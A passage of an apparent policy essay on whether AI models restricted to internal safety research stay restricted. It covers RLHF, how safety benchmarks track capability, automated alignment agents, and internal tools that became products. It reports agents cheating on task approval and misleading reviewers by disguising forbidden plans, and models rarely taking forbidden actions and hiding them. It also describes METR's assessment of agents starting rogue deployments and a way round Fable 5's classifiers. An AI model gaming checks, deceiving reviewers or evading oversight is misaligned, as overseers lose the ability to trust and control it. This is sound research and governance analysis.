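If the two predicted rewards are equal, the probability that a person chooses the first option is 50%. If the first reward is one point higher, the probability is about 73%. The researchers adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted the choices people had made. Meanwhile, they used reinforcement learning to train the robot to earn as much predicted reward as possible. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Human feedback had previously been far too expensive for this kind of training.

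OpenAI's Alignment team later applied the method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which OpenAI was already selling. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and to rank models' answers. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train a new family of models, InstructGPT.

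The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These are safety improvements that paying customers also want. The team also worked to reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of performance on other tasks that the training caused. Reducing this loss is good for safety because it makes companies more likely to adopt the method, but it also makes a better product.

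OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* called the company's commercial service "a very useful environment for our alignment research", because customers brought a wide range of tasks they were willing to pay for. By then, some of the researchers had moved from developing the method to applying it in OpenAI's products, and that effort became a separate team. OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and other companies made the method a standard part of training their chatbots.

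It is hard to say how much RLHF sped up the industry, because ChatGPT also had a better underlying model than the original GPT-3 and a free, simple interface. Training on examples of good conversations might have worked nearly as well, and someone would probably have developed RLHF for commercial reasons anyway. Developing it may also have been worthwhile for safety, because researchers can't easily study the harder problems of human feedback until the basic version works. But a rule based on who uses a model or for what purpose would have allowed the research from the beginning, and would not have stopped companies from using the results to compete.

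### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues tried to measure how closely safety and capability are related. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of mathematics, medical knowledge, common sense and so on. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results.

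They then compared the models' order on that score with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the two orders are identical, 0% means that they are unrelated, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A higher safety score always means a safer model:

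| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
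| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. A safety team could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, and sincerely report the gain as progress on honesty. More capable models tended to do worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, so a team that improves those scores has probably done something that ordinary capability research wouldn't have done.

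The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On a test of general knowledge, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5% when measured by the Brier score, a common formula, but only 20.1% with another formula. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell from argument alone which benchmarks measure something distinct from capability, and should report every new benchmark's correlation with capability.

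These correlations compare finished models, so they don't measure how much a particular piece of research adds to capability. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, but they compared models with the same architecture, so the improvement didn't come from making the model bigger. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark a good test of safety.

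Later studies suggest that the figures are less stable than they look. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge scores and a general knowledge test was 71% when accuracy on safe and unsafe records counted equally, but 16% when the scores measured only how often a model recognised the safe records. The second correlation was 85% for the first nine models they tested and fell as they added more.

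Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one version of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a model. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), by contrast, found that 37 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, were largely correlated.

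*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses the 2024 data to avoid the problem, picking nine benchmarks that it calls "safetywashing-proof". A company could ask the team with the restricted model to aim for better scores on benchmarks like these. That would leave out safety work that no benchmark measures yet, which may well be the most important kind.

### Models that do alignment research

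Deciding which tasks count as safety research becomes harder when the restricted model does the research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the score and tried again. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

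The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in safety research proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the people had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, while people were paid $150.

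In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Most people would call this safety research, but alignment training is also part of preparing a model for sale.

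Chen and colleagues did not test whether their agents could do capability research equally well. The agents could probably do much of it, because little in the procedure is specific to safety. They search the literature, write training code and try to raise a score. The system already tests each trained model on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, to reject methods that make the model worse at them. Someone who wanted a better mathematics model could make the mathematics score the target and leave most of the system unchanged.

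Capability research might even be easier for the agents than safety research. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. OpenAI's agents already complete many short research tasks by themselves, including tasks unrelated to safety.

Training a small model for half an hour is very different from planning a months-long frontier training run. The ten problems also all had good tests, whereas some alignment research has to establish what a good test would be. Skill at noticing that a model is hiding its goals may not help much with making it faster. But for routine experiments, a model that is good at the work the restriction allows will probably also be good at the work it forbids, and training it to be a better alignment researcher will make other teams want it more.

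### How use widens

Drift from safety research into capability research can begin with a reasonable exception. Suppose a training run that costs $1 million a day has stalled, and the engineers can't find the fault. The restricted model could probably find it within an hour. Few executives would refuse to let the engineers use it, and when another run stalls a month later, the engineers will remember that they got permission last time.

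Shared tools spread the model's work to people who don't have accounts. The safety team might connect the restricted model to the program that reviews changes to the company's code, to look for sabotage. This is a good safety use, but the model will also point out ordinary mistakes, and every engineer in the company will soon be getting help from it. Switching it off would then slow them all down.

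People take what they have learned with them when they change teams, as Superalignment's remaining members did. Someone who has spent a year with a restricted model knows which experiments work and which waste time, and will still know this after joining a product team. A company could forbid such moves, but it would lose the benefit of having people who understand safety on its product teams.

Another argument for lifting the restriction is that it wastes capability. A model can help a second team without taking anything from the first except compute, which may be idle at night. This argument is harder to reject when the second team also works on safety. If the restricted model is the company's best tool for finding security flaws, keeping it from the engineers who protect the company's networks leaves everyone less safe. But those engineers also protect the training runs for the next product,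 so giving them the model would support product development too.

Ren and colleagues describe drift in published research on making image recognition robust. Some early work used measures that corrected for a model's general ability. Later researchers moved to measures that didn't, so they could improve their scores just by building more capable models. Academic habits are easier to ignore than a company's rules, so this is only weak evidence about what would happen to a restricted model.

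### Policing the clear cases

A rule can be useful even if nobody can say exactly where it stops applying. Testing whether a model will try to escape from a sandbox is clearly safety research, but not writing product features or producing training data to make the next model better at coding. Even if the company stopped only the obvious violations, the restricted model would contribute much less to the race than an internal model like Model 2, which staff used heavily for coding.

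The company could require someone outside the project to approve each task. A researcher would first write down what the model is to do, why, and who will get the results. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends detailed research plans for using automated systems to improve safety and not only capabilities. A reviewer could more easily spot a request that doesn't fit such a plan.

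Chen and colleagues used a strict version of task approval for their agents. Before each training run, a monitor read the code and rejected it if it broke any of three rules, one of which banned the use of benchmark data. A second check compared the code with the agent's written description. If the agent changed the code afterwards, the code needed approval again. When the researchers later searched the logs of all 1,601 attempts, they still found cheating in 39. In eight of these, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer, for instance by disguising a forbidden plan. The researchers did not report a method from any of the 39 as a success.

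This is encouraging, because the logs showed what had gone unnoticed during approval. But "no benchmark data" is a much clearer rule than "only safety research", and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A reviewer at a company would also have to refuse reasonable requests from colleagues, some of them more senior.

Records of compute use could help catch the largest violations. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends tools to detect AI agents that misuse a company's compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs, and suggests compute limits on experiments. The same tools would catch a person who used the safety team's chips to train a product. They would help much less with changes to the shared training code. A 20-line change might take almost no compute to write and save the company millions of dollars,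 so a reviewer would have to notice it in the request.

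## Internal tools that became commercial products

A reviewer who approves every task can keep a restricted model on safety research, but doesn't decide whether the company later sells it. The fourth premise of the argument for restriction is that the model stays inside the company. In six well-known cases, a developer first limited a model or tool to its staff, to selected outsiders or to research, and within a year put it or a close successor on wider offer:

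| Model or tool | First users | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | Anthropic staff, from spring 2022 | Public launch, March 2023 | 9 to 12 months |
| ChatGPT | Anyone, as a free "research preview", from 30 November 2022 | Paid subscription, announced 1 February 2023 | 2 months |
| LLaMA | Researchers whom Meta approved, from 24 February 2023 | Llama 2, with a commercial licence, 18 July 2023 | Just under 5 months |
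| Claude Code | Anthropic staff, from November 2024 | Public launch, February 2025 | 3 months |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff, from 24 February 2026 | Selected partners, 7 April; its successor Fable 5 for general use, 9 June | 6 weeks, then 9 more |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Selected testers, from 30 September 2026 | Google's Gemini app and search engine, 13 October | 13 days |

Probably none of these was a restricted model in the full sense, with use limited to safety research. The first Claude came closest.

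### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments", according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Prioritizing safety research is less strict than restricting the model to it. Anthropic also counted commercially useful training methods such as RLHF as safety research.

Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (February 2026) reports that Amodei explained the decision on a podcast. He said Anthropic had feared that a launch would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Anthropic could release its own model because, in Amodei's words quoted by NDTV, "the arms race has kicked off". In March 2023, the company had written that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become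 smaller.

Both explanations refer to what rivals had done, and neither mentions a discovery that Claude had become safer. That was consistent with the original reason for the restriction, which was to avoid starting a race, because the race had already started. But it means a competitor could end the restriction at any time by launching its own model. A company that restricted a model to protect its safeguards would need a reason that still applied after a rival's launch.

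Amodei thinks the delay probably gave the world a few extra months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. He has an interest in presenting his company as one that made a sacrifice, although the 2023 document supports the basic story. Losing the lead could make the next restriction harder to defend, because an executive who wants to sell a model can now point to what happened the last time Anthropic waited.

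It is unclear which safeguards Claude had while it was internal, so it's hard to say whether Anthropic dropped any for the launch. Anthropic did add at least one, Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The company published the method in December 2022 and used it to train the Claude it sold. The months without customers may have helped the company finish that work.

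### ChatGPT and LLaMA

Unlike Claude, which was internal at first, ChatGPT was open to anyone from its first day. OpenAI called it a research preview, charged nothing and asked users for feedback. The label may have lowered expectations, but it didn't limit what users could do. After two months, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by one widely quoted estimate, and OpenAI began charging $20 a month for faster and more reliable access.

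OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests and had added a filter that warned about or blocked some unsafe content. Subscribers got essentially the same chatbot with the same protections, so the change from research preview to product didn't remove safeguards. ChatGPT had a greater effect on other companies, since its release, which OpenAI described as research, led Anthropic to stop holding back Claude.

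Meta's LLaMA is a different kind of case because outsiders had the model from the beginning, with limits on how they could use it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence, which it said was meant to prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public file-sharing network, and from then on the research-only rule restrained only people who were willing to follow it.

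Five months after the first release, Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use, though companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta thereby gave up most of one safeguard, its control over who had the model and why. It added another by including chat versions with safety training, which the original LLaMA didn't have. However, Meta also published versions without that training, and anyone who holds a model's weights can train its refusals away.

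The original LLaMA kept its non-commercial licence, but its successor's licence allowed commercial use. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it kept Mythos Preview from the general public and sold a newer model of the same class. A company can therefore keep a promise about one named model and still sell much the same capabilities a few months later. Even if a safety team's model stayed internal, the people building its successor would be working toward a launch date.

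### Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent, a program built around a model, that reads files, writes code and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The case is useful because the people involved have described in detail how an internal tool gained support. It isn't an example of commercial interests overriding a safety restriction, because Anthropic had no dangerous new model to hold back. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, made the first version with the same public interface to Claude that customers used.

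In *Claude Code*, Latent Space's interview with Cherny and the product manager Cat Wu, Cherny says there was "no master plan". An early version looked up what music he was playing and commented on it. Once he let it write code and run commands, he and the colleagues he shared it with started using it every day. In November 2024, two months after the first prototype, his team offered a version to the rest of Anthropic. *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025) reports that about 20% of the engineering department used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth.

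Amodei was surprised enough to ask whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use the tool, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). Cherny told Latent Space that the chart of daily internal users went "vertical" for days, and that the team therefore concluded people outside the company should have the tool too.

Some of Cherny's colleagues wanted to keep the tool internal. FoxxeLabs' *The Accidental Revolution*, a secondary account, reports that they cited competition, arguing that if the tool made Anthropic's engineers faster, selling it would make rivals' engineers faster too. It says those who wanted to sell the tool argued that Anthropic learns about safety by watching real people use its products. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* similarly describes products as a source of feedback on reliability and alignment that laboratory tests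 can't fully provide.

Selling Claude Code led Anthropic to both add and loosen safeguards. When customers asked for a way to fetch web pages, Anthropic worked with its lawyers on a limited version. It would open only addresses that the user had supplied or that appeared on a page it had already fetched, which makes it harder for an attacker to send the agent to a malicious site. Many customers also came to trust Claude Code and wanted it to edit files without asking each time, so Anthropic added a setting that allowed this. Wu described both as popular requests. The file-editing setting removed a human check, although customers could leave it off, and Anthropic's own engineers may have wanted it just as much.

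### Mythos Preview and Fable

Anthropic expected from early training results that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment before giving it to staff widely, to make sure it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. This was the first time Anthropic had done such a review before wide internal use.

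The model passed the review, but wide use and further testing revealed problems the review had not settled. Anthropic saw its models take clearly forbidden actions on rare occasions and, even more rarely, apparently try to hide them. Late in its evaluations, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to trust monitoring of the models' written reasoning too much.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that developers usually use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. The first six weeks of Mythos Preview were partly this ordinary testing period. On 7 April, Anthropic made the unusual decision to withhold the model from the public because of its hacking skills. It gave access to partner organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity.

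According to the system card, Anthropic's safety framework did not require this restriction, so the company could have lifted it at any time without breaking its own policy. Anthropic had also said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to all its users once it had strong enough safeguards. That gave the restriction a better end condition than the first Claude had, because Anthropic had to build those safeguards before it could sell, rather than wait for a rival to act.

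Anthropic did much of the work on Fable 5's safeguards close to launch. In the month before the release, it moved staff from various teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They built classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and stop the main model from answering dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about cyberattacks, for example, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Testers competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around the cyber safeguards, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

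The prospect of sales gave the company a reason to fund safeguards, as it later did at OpenAI. A company is unlikely to move that many people onto safeguards for a model that ten researchers use. The comparison with the 24-hour internal review isn't entirely fair, because attackers are more common among the public than among Anthropic's staff. Even so, Anthropic's account describes far more new work on protecting the world from Fable 5's users than on protecting Anthropic's own systems from Mythos Preview.

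The urgency unexpectedly made the safeguards broader. Anthropic wanted to launch quickly and didn't have time to make its classifiers precise, so it had them block most biology and chemistry questions, including many harmless ones. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes a company representative who acknowledged this and said Anthropic had wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could".

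A rushed launch can therefore produce a filter that is cruder but no weaker. The commercial pressure comes afterwards, from biologists and programmers whose questions it keeps blocking. At launch Anthropic promised to narrow the classifiers as soon as possible. If it does so by making them more accurate, protection won't be reduced. But customers will notice a blocked question immediately, and they may never learn of a dangerous one that got through.

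Release also exposed the safeguards to people outside Anthropic. Because they had access to Fable 5, Amazon researchers were able to find a way to get it to identify software flaws despite its classifiers. On 12 June, the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, so Anthropic made its product slightly worse for paying customers in order to sell it again.

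General release also created new dangers, so a released model can be more dangerous overall than an internal one even if it has many more safeguards. In its risk assessment for Fable 5, Anthropic added the risks that the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. Neither could easily happen with a model that only Anthropic's staff used. Anthropic also gave cybersecurity partners access to Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber classifiers, and planned to admit more partners later.

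### How internal use leads to a launch

Developing a new product is risky, and internal use can make success look more likely. Suppose a company estimates that a coding tool would cost $10 million to develop and $3 million to launch, with a 20% chance of earning $40 million. The expected earnings of $8 million are less than the $13 million cost, so the company wouldn't develop it for sale. But an engineer builds it for colleagues anyway, and half of them are using it within a week. The $10 million has now been spent and the chance of success looks more like 60%, so the company would be spending only another $3 million for expected earnings of $24 million.

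Anthropic now routinely gives new Claude Code features to its employees first and releases only the ones they keep using, according to notes by the programmer Simon Willison.

Internal use also creates employees who want the tool launched. Wu used Claude Code and sent Cherny so much feedback that he asked for her to be its product manager. Such people know the tool well and can show colleagues what it does. As more of Anthropic's researchers came to rely on Claude Code, the company assigned more staff to support it, and a team that has grown around a tool has an interest in its future.

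A restricted model would create fewer of these advocates. Usage of Claude Code rose steeply only when the whole engineering department could try it, which a safety-only rule would prevent. This protection lasts only as long as the rule does. If other teams start using the model, they will learn how it can help them, and some will wonder whether it could also help customers.

The effect on costs would be at least as strong for a restricted model as for a coding tool. Training is a large part of the cost of a frontier model, and the company has to pay for it before the safety team can run any experiments. The team then does some of the work a launch would require when it finds out how the model misbehaves, writes tests and builds monitors. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that it would use the findings to inform the release of future models and their safeguards.

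The company has a good reason to keep an unsafe model internal, but that reason weakens if the safety team succeeds in making the model safe, and a launch becomes easier. Launching might then be reasonable, since a well-tested model with working safeguards is a much better product than an untested one. But managers who expected this outcome would want to know when the team would finish, which would give the model something close to a launch date.

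Some of the pressure to release a model could come from people who worry a great deal about AI. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in mid-2026, argues that a large gap between internal and public models leaves society unprepared and concentrates power in the company with the better model. Public access also lets more researchers study a model and more people use it for defence. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. It advises against delaying a public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

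This objection, like Patel's, is weaker against a restricted model, because such a model may not help build its successor. The essay's points about outside researchers and public understanding still apply, and members of the safety team might find them persuasive.

### Tools that stayed inside

Some useful tools do stay internal. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) mentions Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and reserved for its engineers. Selling it could have revealed some of that data to customers, and Google could already earn money from the different coding assistant it sold them.

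Anthropic said in 2026 that it had no plans to release Model 2, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its launch. Expected commercial value evidently does not guarantee a model's release, especially when a successor will be ready within weeks.

On 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to safety. The first testers concentrated on cyber defence. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google already planned to extend access to AI Ultra subscribers once it considered the model robust enough. Less than two weeks later, Argon was in the Gemini app and in the AI Mode of Google's search engine, according to *Google's Gemini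 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* (Moon, 2026). Google appears to have followed its plan for a staged launch, so the case doesn't show that commercial pressure broke a restriction. It does show that withholding a model "for now" may mean only a short delay.

Internal tools that became successful products are easy to find, whereas a company has little reason to publicise a tool that stayed internal. If Anthropic's engineers built 50 internal tools in 2024 and one became Claude Code, only 2% became products, but outsiders would mostly hear about that one. The six cases therefore can't establish how likely a restricted model is to become a product. They do show that it can happen quickly, and that a developer's statement of its current intentions is weak protection against it.

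Delaney and Acharya, like Patel, expect companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves. AI Futures Notes expects competition and usefulness to push even dangerous models towards release. Both could be right about the same model at different times, because a company may keep a model while it provides an advantage, then sell it once competitors have something similar. Anthropic's explanation for releasing the first Claude fits this pattern, since the gap between Claude and public systems had narrowed by then.

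A model restricted to internal safety research would fit the pattern less well, and the difference makes it more likely to be sold. Anthropic benefits from keeping Model 2 private because its own engineers use it heavily. If only the safety team could use it, Anthropic would lose most of that benefit and would be giving up sales without getting faster research in return. The restriction would keep the model out of the race between companies, but it would also remove the strongest selfish reason not to sell it.

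## Rules that could make the restriction hold

A company with little selfish reason to keep a model restricted may still do so if the rule is hard to change. The argument for restriction assumes that the model is used only for safety research (its third premise) and stays inside the company (its fourth). A rule could make both true, but only until someone with the power to lift it wants to. That power could lie with the chief executive, the board, an outside reviewer or a regulator.

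### The chief executive and the board

Anthropic's chief executive already has much of this power. Under version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may then develop or deploy. They usually tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards.

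A restriction that the chief executive can lift still has some value, because lifting it would break a public promise. But the chief executive also sets research targets, answers to investors and worries about rivals, so all the pressures on the model reach the person who can lift the restriction. Anthropic's waiting period for capability research is already much shorter than the one Amodei recommends.

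Executives can act quickly, which helps when something goes wrong. A sensible rule would therefore make it easy to stop the model and hard to widen its use. Anyone on the safety team could pause it, but opening it to another team would require more than the chief executive's approval.

If the board also had to agree, the decision would involve people who don't run research teams. However, directors learn about a model mainly from the executives who want to use it, and can't always enforce their decisions, as OpenAI's board found when it fired Altman.

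When a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the decision, and Anthropic must describe what it knows about its competitors' models and what it has done to make the public aware of the risks. These requirements would apply if an executive argued that every researcher might as well have the restricted model because a rival's researchers already had something similar. But an executive who wanted to avoid the two extra votes would have a reason to argue instead that the model was safe enough, since the requirements don't cover that argument.

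Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes may have been minor, but Anthropic could remove a restriction written into this policy without warning outsiders.

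Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter than its own rules. It recommends that, once AI can automate much of AI research, companies have an internal usage policy backed by controls that even the chief executive and the engineers with the most access can't easily get around. For a restricted model, that might mean no one could create a new account alone.

### What Anthropic must report

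Anthropic has promised to report on its riskiest internal models, but not to limit any internal model to particular tasks permanently. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover the models it has released and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either from automated research or from misalignment in settings where the model could do great damage. If Anthropic determines between reports that it has such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

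The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly higher than before, not when staff first use the model. If staff start using a model on 1 March and the company makes that determination on 20 March, the analysis is due by 19 April, seven weeks after use began. Mythos Preview reached outside partners within six weeks of its first internal use.

The policy requires Anthropic to always cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever the purpose of the research. A safety team that set hundreds of agents to work on alignment experiments would bring its model under the rule, just as a team building the next Claude would. This makes sense, because an agent that can start training runs overnight could do much the same damage whatever it is studying. But a dozen people who gave a restricted model one task at a time might never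 trigger the rule, and Anthropic decides what counts as large-scale.

At least 200 employees see the complete report, while the public may get a redacted version. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the redactions remove information needed to judge the risk. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. It receives a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic asks it to publish its comments within 30 days. The reviewer can publicly say that a decision was wrong but can't reverse the decision.

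These rules could reveal drift but would not prevent it. If a risk report described a safeguard as "only the safety team may use this model", Anthropic would have to keep to that description or report any noteworthy change, generally in a later report. Reports can be up to six months apart, so the public might not learn that other teams were using the model until long after those teams had come to depend on it.

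### METR's inspection of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how much an outside reviewer can learn about internal models when companies cooperate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving.

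METR assessed whether AI agents had the means to start a "rogue deployment", whether they might try, and whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them hard to detect and shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

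In the pilot, METR assessed each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and it designed the assessment to recur at intervals instead of coinciding with releases. Both features would suit a restricted model, which would otherwise have no obvious inspection date because it never goes on sale. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

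It had serious limits, which METR described openly. A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its unpublished information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal, so readers can't tell whether any company besides the four named in the report took part and then left. Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

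METR also wanted to keep good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly supported nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An inspector who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften criticism. Companies could also withdraw partway through the assessment, and one whose safeguards had deteriorated would be the most likely to do so.

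The reviewer's independence could come from the law instead. Altman told reporters on a visit to Congress that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense", according to notes quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*. He also said he was open to mandatory testing before release, but that the right version mattered a lot.

### What the laws require

Many AI safety rules, like those for other products, apply before a sale. METR compares them with crash tests for cars, which make sense when the main danger is to the customer. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would evaluate new models before their broad release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That body would never evaluate a model restricted to internal research.

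Three sets of rules do address internal use. California adopted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December and takes effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show how they will meet the act's requirements. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared what these rules demand of models that stay inside a company:

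| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for managing risks | Public, and must cover internal use | Public, and must cover internal use | Must cover a model's whole life, including development |
| Regular reports | Confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter | Confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter | Detailed report on each model placed on the market |
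| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report even if the company never releases the model |
| New assessment after changes | Company sets the criteria | Company sets the criteria | When the company has reason to think its earlier safety case no longer holds |

Both state laws require a company to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to register and renew every two years, so the state will at least know which companies to ask. California has no register, but it protects employees who report dangers if their job involves managing the risk of serious incidents. The company must offer them an anonymous channel and monthly updates on its response to their report. An engineer in another department who noticed that a product team was using the safety team's model might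 not have this protection.

None of these rules would prevent a company from widening a restricted model's use. The state laws might help a little by making it harder to lift the restriction secretly, if the company wrote the restriction into its public plan. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, all three sets of rules require developers to implement their plans as well as write them, so ignoring the restriction could be a violation. But a company can lift the restriction by rewriting its plan. Both state laws give it 30 days to publish a material change, so other teams could use the model for a month before the change became public.

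Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the rules, one of which is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the compute they use or how much the company relies on the results. A safety team with 30 members and hundreds of AI agents would make little use of its model if measured by users, but a great deal if measured by compute.

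The rules are also written as if a model stays the same between assessments. Customers want a product that behaves consistently, so companies release distinct versions. An internal model has no such customers, so its developer might assess it in January, then train it further on company code and give it new tools throughout February. By March it could be far more capable, even though the company had judged each change too small to report. Gradual changes in how the company uses the model could go unreported in the same way.

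The third gap is that regulators depend on companies for information. When a company releases a model, users, journalists and competitors soon find its faults. They can't do this with an internal model, and the quarterly summaries under the state laws don't include the test results behind them. A Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the federal government request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials would first have to know which developers to ask, and the bill's main penalty would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

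*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also describes external oversight of internally deployed models as limited. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". California should in principle be able to learn from the quarterly summaries whether this is true of the companies it regulates, but the public can't read them.

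### The exemption for research

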